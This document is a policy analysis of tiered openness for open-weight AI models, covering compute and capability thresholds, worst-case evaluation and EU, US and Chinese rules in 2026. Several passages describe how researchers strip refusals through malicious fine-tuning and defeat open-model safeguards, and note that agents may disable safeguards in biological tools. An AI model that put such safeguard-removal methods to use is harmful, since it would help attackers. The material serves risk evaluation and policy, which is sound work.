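Some developers of biological models have already made their own tiers. EvolutionaryScale, an American company, published the weights of a small version of its protein model ESM3 in 2024 and offered larger versions through a hosted service. This looks like tiered openness, although companies also have commercial reasons to keep their best models on their own servers.

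Developers can also limit what a model learns. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) reports that leaving viral proteins out of ESM3's training data noticeably reduced its performance on virus-related tests. The makers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, animals and plants. The aim is to keep the model useful for most of biology while removing the most worrying part. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) warn in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that excluding data may not be enough on its own.

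Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. In *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends "managed access", in which different users get different degrees of access. *BioTIER* finds little guidance on how to give verified researchers this kind of access, and says most policies assume that access is either public or private.

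*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes acting earlier, by restricting a narrow set of newly created data that could give models dangerous abilities while leaving most biological data open. This approach suits a field with many small developers, because restricting one dataset could affect every model they might otherwise train on it. It would not help with data that is already public.

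### What each test misses

The main argument for a generality test is that evaluators can look only for harms they have thought of. Even among familiar harms, they have given less attention to chemical weapons than to biological weapons, and they usually assess one tool at a time although an attacker might combine several. A model with a wide range of untrained abilities may have dangerous ones that nobody has thought to test for. If someone discovers them after the weights are public, it is too late to restrict access.

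A model's breadth suggests unknown dangers only when the model is also good at what it does. Breadth is therefore a good reason for caution about the most capable general models, but a poor reason to close every general model. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, has many abilities that nobody tested, but nearly all are weak versions of things people can do without it.

The generality test is also cheaper to apply. A developer can estimate training compute without hiring a virologist, whereas hazard testing needs experts, and the RAND team assessed only 57 of the 1,131 tools it found. RAND is now building an observatory that will search for new biological tools, screen them partly automatically and pass the important ones to experts. It also plans a calculator that developers can use to estimate the risk of their own tools. Both should make hazard testing cheaper, though a developer's answers about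 its own tool are weaker evidence than an independent test.

Supporters of hazard tests have the better case on fairness, because their rule restricts a model for something it can do. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) describes a version that Anthropic favours, which would require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. The law firm thinks rules based on capability are easier to justify than rules based on openness, since regulators generally care about foreseeable risk and the likelihood of harm. The same reasoning counts against restricting a model merely because it is broad.

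Mishcon de Reya warns that a rich company can afford testing more easily than a small open-source team, and says that AI companies should not set the thresholds alone. Anthropic would exempt smaller developers. Such an exemption makes sense for small language models, but it would leave a serious gap in biology, where a university group can build a high-risk tool.

The two tests work better together if breadth determines how much testing a model needs and hazard determines its tier. A weather model would need almost no testing, while a protein-design model would need thorough testing in biology and none in hacking. A strong general-purpose model would need testing for the whole list of harms, and a clean result would be weaker evidence of safety because the testers could have missed more. Small chatbots would stay in the open tier after a few simple checks.

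### Whether autonomy needs its own axis

Aguirre's scheme counts autonomy and generality separately because a broad model may be unable to work alone, while a self-driving car works alone but only at one task. The generality test doesn't measure autonomy, but some hazard tests do, since completing a 32-step cyberattack test requires planning and persistence.

There is a reasonable case against making autonomy a separate criterion for sorting models. Suppose a model can run a warehouse for a week without supervision but knows nothing useful about weapons or hacking. Restricting access to it for its autonomy alone would repeat the mistake that a generality test makes with small chatbots. Autonomy also depends on the software around a model, so a model's score could change even if its weights did not.

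Loss of control is different, because the ability to act without people is a large part of the danger. Autonomy can also make other hazards worse. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, examines what happens when a general-purpose agent operates specialised biological tools. Using these tools often requires choosing the right one, preparing the data, typing commands and interpreting technical results. An agent could do much of this for a beginner, and could help an expert by coordinating several tools and refining a design over many rounds.

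The evidence is still preliminary. The Forum cites tests by RAND in which agents could already choose and operate biological tools at a basic level. It also cites experiments suggesting that safeguards inside individual tools are unlikely to be enough, since an agent may bypass or disable them. Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much easier agents make these tools to use, or on how the combination changes the overall risk. The Forum's members sell general-purpose models, and its paper asks much of both toolmakers and those companies, but neither fact affects whether the concern is sound.

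On balance, evaluators should measure autonomy separately and count it towards a model's tier when it makes a specific harm more likely. An extra score for the biological tool would not solve the problem the Forum describes, because the autonomy belongs to a different model. Evaluators might approve a design tool for open release because only trained biologists can operate it. If a year later an AI agent can operate it for anyone, the tool has become more dangerous even though its weights have not changed. The evaluators could move the next version to the closed tier, but people would still have copies of the first.

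## Setting the threshold and testing against it

A regulator who sorts models by danger still has to decide how much danger is too much. The three common ways to set that limit are to cap training compute, to allow only models no more capable than those people can already download, or to define a level of dangerous ability and have evaluators test each model against it.

### Estimating training compute

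Developers usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, N is the number of parameters (weights) the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Running a token through the network takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The formula is approximate because it leaves out some smaller operations.

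Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

This is about seven times the European Commission's threshold for presuming a model is general-purpose, and about a fourteenth of the 10²⁵ operations above which the EU presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk".

Many newer models are sparse. They contain a large number of smaller networks, which developers call experts, and use only a few of them for each token. N then covers only the parameters in use. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI built for agent work and released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses 32 billion for each token. Moonshot AI trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens:

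C ≈ 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴

Kimi K2 was trained with well under 10²⁵ operations, so a rule that closed every model above that threshold would have left it open. The rule would have closed Llama 3.1 405B, a weaker agent that Meta published a year earlier. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, so training it on a similar amount of text took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly 13 times as many as Kimi K2.

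Kimi K3, which completed the 32-step attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts, could also fall below the threshold. According to the data-security company Druva, it has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 50 billion for each token. Training it on as much text as Kimi K2 was trained on would take about 4.7 × 10²⁴ operations. Reaching 10²⁵ operations would take more than 33 trillion tokens.

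Druva's figures also show how much sparser models have become. A sparse model that the French company Mistral released in December 2023 had 46.7 billion parameters and used 12.9 billion for each token. Kimi K3 has 60 times as many parameters but uses only about four times as many for each token, so it needs only about four times as much computation per token.

### Why a fixed compute limit drifts

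Developers can build increasingly capable models under a fixed limit of 10²⁵ operations, mainly because training methods improve. Suppose, to use an invented rate, that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year. After three years, a developer could stay within the limit and match a model that would once have taken 8 × 10²⁵ operations. To keep covering the same abilities, the regulator would have to cut the limit to an eighth, which would also catch many harmless models trained with older methods. Toh and Jain give this drift as a reason for using compute only to set a minimum tier, which other evidence can raise.

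Distillation also weakens the limit, because a small model can learn from millions of answers written by a stronger one, and the formula counts only the small model's own training. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens counts as 7.2 × 10²³ operations, whether people or a much larger model wrote the text. A regulator could add the larger model's compute to the total, but a developer who collected the answers through a rival's interface would not know that figure.

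The limit also leaves out the computation used to run a model. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 6.4 × 10¹⁰ operations for a model with 32 billion active parameters. A 500-token answer therefore takes about 3.2 × 10¹³ operations. If the model first reasons for 100,000 tokens, the total is about 200 times higher, and the answer to a hard problem is often much better, with the same weights and training compute.

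Users can also run a model many times and keep the best result. Kimi K3's test roughly suggests a 10% chance of success for each attempt at the simulated attack. At that rate, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. A real defender might notice the first failure and block the rest, but an attacker can practise unnoticed on a copy of the target's software.

How much a compute limit can achieve depends on the ability in question. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) distinguish between bounded and unbounded performance measures. A bounded measure has a ceiling. A model that diagnoses cassava disease, for instance, cannot do better than being right every time. Cheap models eventually come close to that ceiling, so frontier-level ability spreads to many people. On an unbounded measure, developers with more compute can stay ahead. Fogelson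 and colleagues warn that the two cases may call for opposite policies, and that regulators need to know which one applies to fields such as software engineering and synthetic biology. If helping someone make a known pathogen is a bounded task, a compute limit can only delay the spread of that ability.

### Comparing a model with what people can already download

A relative threshold avoids some of this drift. In the simplest version, a developer may publish a model if it is no more capable than the best one already available for download. As training methods improve and better models come out, the threshold rises without anyone having to revise a number.

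The reasoning depends on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already possible. If an attacker can already download a model that explains how to exploit a software flaw, a second model with the same skill makes little difference. Keeping the second one closed would limit its legitimate users and protect almost nobody. The OECD's *AI openness* recommends this kind of comparison instead of asking whether open models are good or bad in general.

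The result depends on which alternatives the model is compared with. The OECD includes closed commercial systems and search engines. But a closed model is a poor baseline if its safeguards stop attackers from using its abilities. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI. GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, and it refused none of the dangerous ones. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. An attacker would therefore gain more from GLM-5.2 than a comparison of abilities suggests.

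An open release can also add risks that have little to do with the model's skill. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Comparing test scores would not reveal this risk.

### How small steps add up

Test scores vary from run to run, so a regulator applying a relative line has to allow some tolerance. Call the ability of today's best open model A₀ and the tolerance d. If each new release uses the full tolerance and becomes the next baseline, the ability of the best open model after n releases is:

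Aₙ = A₀ + nd

Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points on its index in early 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If a regulator treated a 1-point difference between releases as noise, eight successive releases could add up to an improvement of that size while each stayed within that margin. The OECD calls this the "boiling frog" effect and advises against relying on marginal comparisons alone.

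The danger can rise less evenly than the score. Seven small improvements might make little difference to a beginner trying to break into a hospital's network. The eighth model might score only slightly higher than the seventh, yet be able to finish the attack without help.

Removing the tolerance would not stop the baseline from ratcheting up. Even if developers who follow the rule could only match the best open model, the baseline would rise whenever a stronger model was published from another country, released in violation of the rule, or stolen and leaked. Everyone else could then publish up to the new level, so the limit would in practice depend on the least careful developer.

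Comparing models field by field doesn't help much either. Suppose one open model is excellent at biology and poor at hacking, and another is the reverse. A third model that matched the better of the two in each field would pass the test, even though no attacker has had both skills in one model before.

A regulator could instead compare every release with what people could download on a fixed date, such as 1 January 2026. Small steps would then count towards a single total. But the comparison would become less realistic each month, because nobody can withdraw the models published since. A developer could be barred from publishing a model weaker than ones already on thousands of computers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, suggest a looser remedy, in which developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different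 threshold. Z.AI and Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework jointly.

A relative threshold can also be too strict. It would block a model that was much better than its predecessors at translation but no better at anything dangerous, unless the regulator compared only dangerous abilities. Politics could also slow the threshold's rise. In July 2026, when officials in Washington were discussing limits on open models, Lambert (2026) predicted in *6 months to live for open models* that any such threshold would rise more slowly for open models than for closed ones, partly because the companies selling closed models lobby more effectively.

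The choice of test can even change which open model ranks first. *NIBench* (2026) compared 19 models on 56 tasks in the analysis of brain scans, scoring each task from 0 to 1. When researchers gave the models a detailed protocol, the best closed model scored 0.994 and the best open one 0.845. Without the protocol, the top scores were 0.949 and 0.658, so the gap almost doubled. The leading open model also changed, from a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 122 billion parameters to one with 27 billion. The researchers ran the open models on their own machines, and these models were far smaller than Kimi K3, so the gap is weak evidence about the strongest open models. Still, a regulator could get a different baseline by changing the instructions.

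### Testing a model after changing it

A capability line is a hazard test with a limit on how much a model may help with each harm. Evaluators can test a hosted model as customers will use it, with its filters and refusals in place, but for an open-weight model they have to test what it could do after other people modify it.

Refusals provide little assurance here. Researchers from the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI defeated the safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight language models they tested, according to the university's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026). Toh and Jain cite an experiment that removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that developers can only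 hope to make such tampering burdensome.

OpenAI's preparation of gpt-oss is a good example of how to test for this. One of its biology tests asked for long written answers, and the version that OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it refused to answer. That score says nothing about how much the model knew. In OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025), the company therefore describes "malicious fine-tuning", in which its own staff tried to make the model as dangerous as they could:

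1. They trained a copy of the model to stop refusing.
2. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with access to a web browser. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts.
3. For hacking, they trained it to write and run code to solve "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.
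4. They compared the results with those of other open-weight models and OpenAI's own closed model o3.

Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than o3, which was itself below OpenAI's "High" risk level in biology and hacking. But Zhang reports that gpt-oss was only 1.2 percentage points behind o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 scored similarly, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. However, OpenAI found that models fell far short of experts on tasks such as finding errors in laboratory protocols.

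OpenAI tested the modified model against two thresholds: whether it reached the "High" level, and whether it was much more dangerous than other open models. It concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological abilities available to the public.

OpenAI also asked outsiders, including METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review the method. METR examined whether the tests could show that malicious fine-tuning would take gpt-oss to the "High" level in biology and chemistry or in hacking. Its review is useful evidence about the method, but it did not assess the model's overall abilities or judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

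*Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing criteria that account for the particular risks of open release. It also reviews how developers tested 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the criteria numbered PE1 to PE4, and most met none. The other 36 families are not necessarily dangerous, but a regulator who adopted a capability threshold today could seldom rely on developers' existing tests to apply it.

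There are also many ways to change a model besides fine-tuning it. Tse and colleagues list editing particular weights, removing parts of the network, compressing it, merging it with another model and adjusting its internal activity while it runs. They recommend trying the full range. Testing a model with ordinary questions shows only the minimum it could do in the worst case. Simulated attacks on the weights give a better estimate of the maximum, but they cannot prove that nobody will find a stronger attack. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise treats malicious fine-tuning as a necessary part of any worst-case assessment.

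### Deciding who the attacker is

A test result means little unless the evaluators say what kind of user it applies to. A model might give a trained virologist nothing new but help a student a great deal. It might also be useless to someone who cannot program but dangerous when used by a team that can retrain it.

Zhang proposes that developers use six attributes to describe potential attackers before testing begins. The table applies these attributes to two imaginary attackers who want to break into company networks.

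| Attribute | Lone beginner | Organised criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Can download and run a model | Can fine-tune a large model and build agent software |
| Prior domain knowledge | Has read some online guides | Includes experienced hackers |
| Organisational capacity | Works alone | Divides the work among ten people |
| Operational infrastructure | One gaming computer | Rented servers and stolen accounts |
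| Financial capacity | A few hundred dollars | Several million dollars |
| Time horizon | A few weekends | A year or more |

Evaluators could assess the risk from the beginner with an uplift study in which novices use a version of the model without safeguards. For the risk from the group, they would need to fine-tune the model themselves, with a budget and expertise similar to the group's. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss was closer to the second test.

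Zhang compares specifying the attacker before testing to clinical trials, where researchers often register their analysis plan before they see the data. A developer that chooses the attacker after seeing the results can pick the one that makes them look reassuring. Describing attackers with a shared set of attributes would also let outsiders compare tests from different companies, which is difficult when one company uses "attacker" to mean a curious teenager and another uses it to mean a government laboratory.

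One of the two attackers in the table can help the other. Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and skill, so the direct risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups. But such a group can remove a model's safeguards, train it for an attack and publish the result, which a beginner then only has to download. Evaluators should therefore build the most dangerous version that a skilled team could make, and test it with both novices and experts.

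### Leaving room for later improvement

A test before release measures what evaluators can get a model to do at the time, but the weights may stay in circulation for years. During those years, other people may collect better training data, write better agent software or connect the model to new tools. The regulator has to leave a safety margin for the capabilities these changes could add.

Let S be the highest danger score that evaluators reach after changing the model, L the level at which the danger becomes unacceptable, and m the margin. The developer may publish the weights only if:

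S + m ≤ L

Suppose the regulator sets L at 70 on a test of hacking ability, and the modified model scores 58. A margin of 10 brings the total to 68, so the developer may publish the model, but a margin of 15 brings it to 73, and the model stays closed. The choice of margin can therefore decide a model's tier even when everyone agrees on the test and the score.

The right margin depends on how S and L change after release. S can only rise, because people will keep the methods they find for getting more out of the model. L can also change, because society can tolerate a more capable model if software companies repair the flaws it could exploit, or if DNA suppliers check every order for dangerous sequences. A release is safe in the long run if S stays below L at every later date, so choosing the margin means guessing how quickly attackers will improve compared with defenders.

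Tse and colleagues reach a similar position without using algebra. They argue that an open-weight model should count as crossing a danger threshold at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because more people can modify it and nobody can supervise how they use it. They would set the threshold by considering together where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after modification, and how well society can withstand the harm. Whether a given model is acceptable could therefore change from year to year. They expect that defenders could use open models to strengthen society's resilience, which might allow higher thresholds later.

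They give no numbers for any of the four and recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each. This is reasonable given how little anyone can measure, but a developer could not tell in advance whether its model would pass. Z.AI publishes open-weight models, so it would be judging its own products. Its support for stricter thresholds is notable because they would apply to its own releases.

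### Comparing the three lines

The three approaches fail in different ways, and each can wrongly open some models and wrongly close others.

| | Compute limit | Relative line | Capability line |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | A short calculation | The same tests on the new model and its rivals | Specialists, repeated fine-tuning and long test runs |
| **When the developer knows the answer** | Before training | At release | After training, with early signs from partly trained versions |
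| **Predictability** | High | Low, since another company's release can move the line | Moderate, if the regulator publishes the tests and margin in advance |
| **Dangerous models it may open** | Efficient, distilled or specialised models | Models as dangerous as one already public | Models whose abilities the evaluators failed to find |
| **Harmless models it may close** | Large models with no dangerous skills | Models that are better only at harmless tasks | Models that do well on written tests but give little practical help |

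The relative line has a serious timing problem, because a developer may spend months and many millions of dollars on a model before learning what it will have to match. By Raschka's figures, Amazon Ergo was 84 days further behind the closed models than Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December 2026. A company whose new model fell between those two might be free to publish it only because Kimi K3.1 Pro was already public, a reason unrelated to the new model's safety.

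The main objection to a capability line is that testing models against it is burdensome. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* that evaluations should give meaningful information about risk without imposing an excessive burden. In its account of that work, the European Commission describes a trade-off in which more informative tests tend to need more time, data, computing power or access to sensitive systems.

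A compute limit is therefore best used to decide which language models need the expensive tests, while a capability threshold determines the tier. A biological tool should not be exempt just because its training run was small. Comparing open models with the best closed models helps set testing priorities. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing and an outside audit for open models that surpass the best closed models, standard tests for those that match them, and lighter checks for those well below them.

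That doesn't settle what to do when the tests are inconclusive, which may become common. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. In the same month, after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction.

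If a regulator required proof of safety, no capable model would ever be released openly. But if it allowed the release of every model that nobody had proved dangerous, it would eventually make a mistake it couldn't reverse, whereas a developer can always publish a closed model later. This is a reason to wait when the doubt concerns a grave harm, though people who need to run the model themselves must go without it in the meantime.

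Tse and colleagues handle doubtful cases with an intermediate category between full release and suspension. The developer can offer the model to vetted researchers or through an API while it continues testing, and publish the weights if the results are good enough. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Selected security partners tested the model first, other customers then got access through an API, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

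## What governments have adopted

As of December 2026, the European Union, the United States and China have no law in force that lets anyone publish some models and requires the rest to be offered only through an interface. EU law reduces paperwork for open models, except the largest. The US government reviews the strongest closed models before release and exempts open ones. China's government long encouraged developers to publish model weights, but in October 2026 it proposed export controls that come closer to tiered openness than the European or American rules.

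### The European Union's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers who offer general-purpose models in Europe. The Commission identifies these models mainly by their training compute and ability to generate language. Developers who release a model openly are exempt from some of these duties. To qualify, they must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share it, and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use.

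The European Commission's 2025 guidelines interpret the AI Act's open-source exemption strictly. A model does not qualify if its licence allows only research use or requires companies with very many users to ask for separate permission. Meta's Llama licence has the second restriction, so Llama models would not get the exemption even though anyone can download them.

A model also loses the exemption if it poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes this risk when training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations.

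| Duty | Closed model without systemic risk | Open model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
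| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for systemic risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, and can argue that the model is safe enough to escape the classification. The Commission can also classify a smaller model as posing systemic risk, based on its abilities or how many people use it. It could use this power on efficient models such as Kimi K2, which fall below the threshold.

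The Act adds duties for large open models but does not forbid developers to publish them. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, also allows for publication. It requires them to protect the weights of a model with systemic risk only until they publish or delete those weights. Signatories also promise not to release such a model unless they judge its risks acceptable. This could keep a dangerous model closed, but it relies on the developer's own judgement.

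The main change in 2026 is that the Commission gained the power, on 2 August, to enforce the duties for new models that began in August 2025. It can now evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order could shut down a hosted service in Europe, but the Commission would have to act before release if the model were open.

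European officials also have political reasons to favour open models, since governments and companies that run a model themselves depend less on American providers. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that relying on open models may only replace one dependency with another, because Chinese models dominate open-weight use worldwide.

### American support for open weights

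In 2024, after President Biden ordered a report on AI models with widely available weights, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restricting them. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence about the risks and be ready to act if they grew, which could include creating a closed tier later.

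In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models anywhere in the world. The rule did not cover published weights. According to Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, the Trump administration rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect, which left the government without a legal tool for controlling published weights.

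President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further than NTIA by encouraging open models. It said they had "geostrategic value" because businesses and researchers around the world might adopt them as standards. The plan let developers decide whether to publish their models and promised a supportive environment, including better access to computing power for start-ups and academics.

Chinese models complicated this position in 2026, because the world is less likely to build on open American models when the best open models are Chinese. Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026) reported that in mid-July a White House official did not rule out executive action on China-related concerns about open models. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 two days after the official spoke and published its weights later that month.

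Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials have discussed using government purchasing rules, threatening to put Chinese companies on a trade blacklist, and publicly pressuring American companies that use Chinese models. One source said the administration preferred to publicise the models' security weaknesses and encourage American alternatives. These measures would discourage people from using Chinese models, but wouldn't stop Chinese developers from publishing more.

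The technology industry was divided. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang publicly defended open models, and an industry letter from Microsoft (2026) warned against relying on a few closed ones. In The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, former Commerce Department official Christopher Padilla calls the dispute a "cage fight" mostly about money and market power. Industry officials expected no hard measures before Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September.

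The government also tests Chinese open models after their release. The think tank CNAS (2026) counts five reports by CAISI since January 2025. CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. CAISI can use such reports to warn American companies about a model, but they come too late to affect its release.

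### A framework for closed models only

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary system for testing AI models before release. White House staff showed the resulting framework to industry on 4 August but did not plan to publish it. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition.

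A participating company submits its model for a 30-day government review before release. During the review, the company has to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it, and log who does. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

The framework excludes open models and says that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) points out that this leaves out the models that worry Washington most, including those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Some American companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could still submit a model. A few feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

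This is close to the reverse of tiered openness, because the framework covers models offered through an interface but not models released as open weights. Suppose two American companies finish equally capable models on the same day, and both models can help an attacker break into a hospital's network. The first company plans to offer its model through an interface, where it can block customers, add filters and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. It waits 30 days while officials review the model. The second company publishes its model's weights that afternoon without review, and can never withdraw them.

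It also gives companies a reason to publish if they want to avoid the review. This reason is probably weak for OpenAI and Anthropic, which earn their money by selling access to closed models. It could matter more to a company trying to catch up, with less revenue to lose.

TechCentral.ie suggests that the White House made the exemption to help the United States compete with China. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) adds that the framework relies on companies wanting to be on good terms with the US government, which gives Chinese developers little reason to cooperate. Reviewing only American open models might delay them relative to their Chinese rivals without making the Chinese models any safer.

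The government can also review closed models to learn what open models will soon be able to do. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, cites AISI's July 2026 estimate that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. This is a good reason to review closed models first, but it does not justify leaving an equally capable American open model unreviewed.

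Another argument for the exemption is that people can remove an open model's safeguards within minutes, so there is little point in checking them. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* rejects the exemption because any good reason to supervise closed models applies to open ones too. The ease of removing safeguards is a reason to change the test. Officials could remove them first and then measure what the model can do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

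The exemption may not last. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials at the August meeting said they were considering whether to include open-weight models. According to an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, opponents of that change would accept a government requirement that companies disclose serious security incidents, pay for independent cybersecurity research, protect intellectual property, and prevent rogue deployments in restricted countries. Under these terms, developers would not need federal permission to publish weights or face indefinite liability for what strangers later built with them.

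These proposals would protect small developers from a cost they could not predict, since developers who publish a model don't know who will modify it. But disclosure comes after the harm, and a developer who faced neither review before release nor liability afterwards would have little legal reason to hold back a dangerous model.

The US government has fewer options once a model is public. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help then, but only at the right chokepoints.

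### Why China has encouraged open weights

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so Beijing's decisions affect how much any other country could achieve by controlling access to its general models. Cheung and Wang find several reasons for Beijing's support of open models. China has far less computing power than the United States. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that it had about 5% as much, which left it two years behind. Publishing models lets developers around the world improve them and Chinese chipmakers adapt their hardware to run them.

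The Chinese state also has uses for open weights at home. Government offices, banks and the armed forces can run open-weight models offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut off their access. The models also give China influence abroad. The legal scholar Zhang Huibin argues that countries that adopt them will naturally accept the accompanying technical standards.

Companies also have commercial motives for releasing models openly. A director at Z.AI said that open releases had made the company well known, and that American customers would not accept a Chinese company's API. ByteDance, however, keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has sold access to one of its strongest Qwen models without publishing the weights.

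China's government has encouraged open-source AI while also seeking to control it. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that Xi told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". In the same speech, he called for new laws and systems for monitoring risk, according to Trivium China (2026). Earlier that month, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. The options included barring public release, according to CNAS (2026).

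Chinese scholars had by then proposed tiers of their own. At a meeting organised by China's highest court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three:

- Developers of basic and general-purpose open-source technology would only have to file information with a regulator.
- Frontier and strategic technology would need a security assessment and face export controls.
- Technology central to national security would normally stay closed, with limited exceptions under strict control.

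Another scholar, Huang Li, proposed a test based more narrowly on hazards. It would bar developers from publishing the weights of a model that people could use to work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or to find flaws in computer systems. Chen's scheme would protect China's strategic advantages as well as public safety, so a strong model with no dangerous skills might stay closed under it but be open under Huang's.

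### The export controls China proposed in October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover the transfer of restricted models abroad but not access through APIs, websites and apps. A Chinese company could therefore sell foreigners the use of a restricted model more freely than it could give them the weights. Tiered openness makes the same distinction, while the American framework reverses it.

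In practice, restricting exports also restricts publishing, because people abroad can download anything on a public website. The commerce ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports and said the controls would not apply to technology already in the public domain.

The draft uses several sorting rules at once. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, describes them from a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. A large model meets the draft's numerical criteria if it passes any of three marks:

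- Its developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it.
- It has more than 2 trillion parameters.
- Its capability is among the top ten in the world.

A model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would pass the parameter threshold but probably not the compute threshold. Kimi K3 uses about 50 billion parameters for each token, so reaching 10²⁶ operations would take more than 330 trillion tokens of training text, over 20 times as much as Moonshot AI used for Kimi K2. A threshold on total parameters catches large sparse models that a compute threshold would miss, but a developer could easily avoid it by building a somewhat smaller model and training it for longer.

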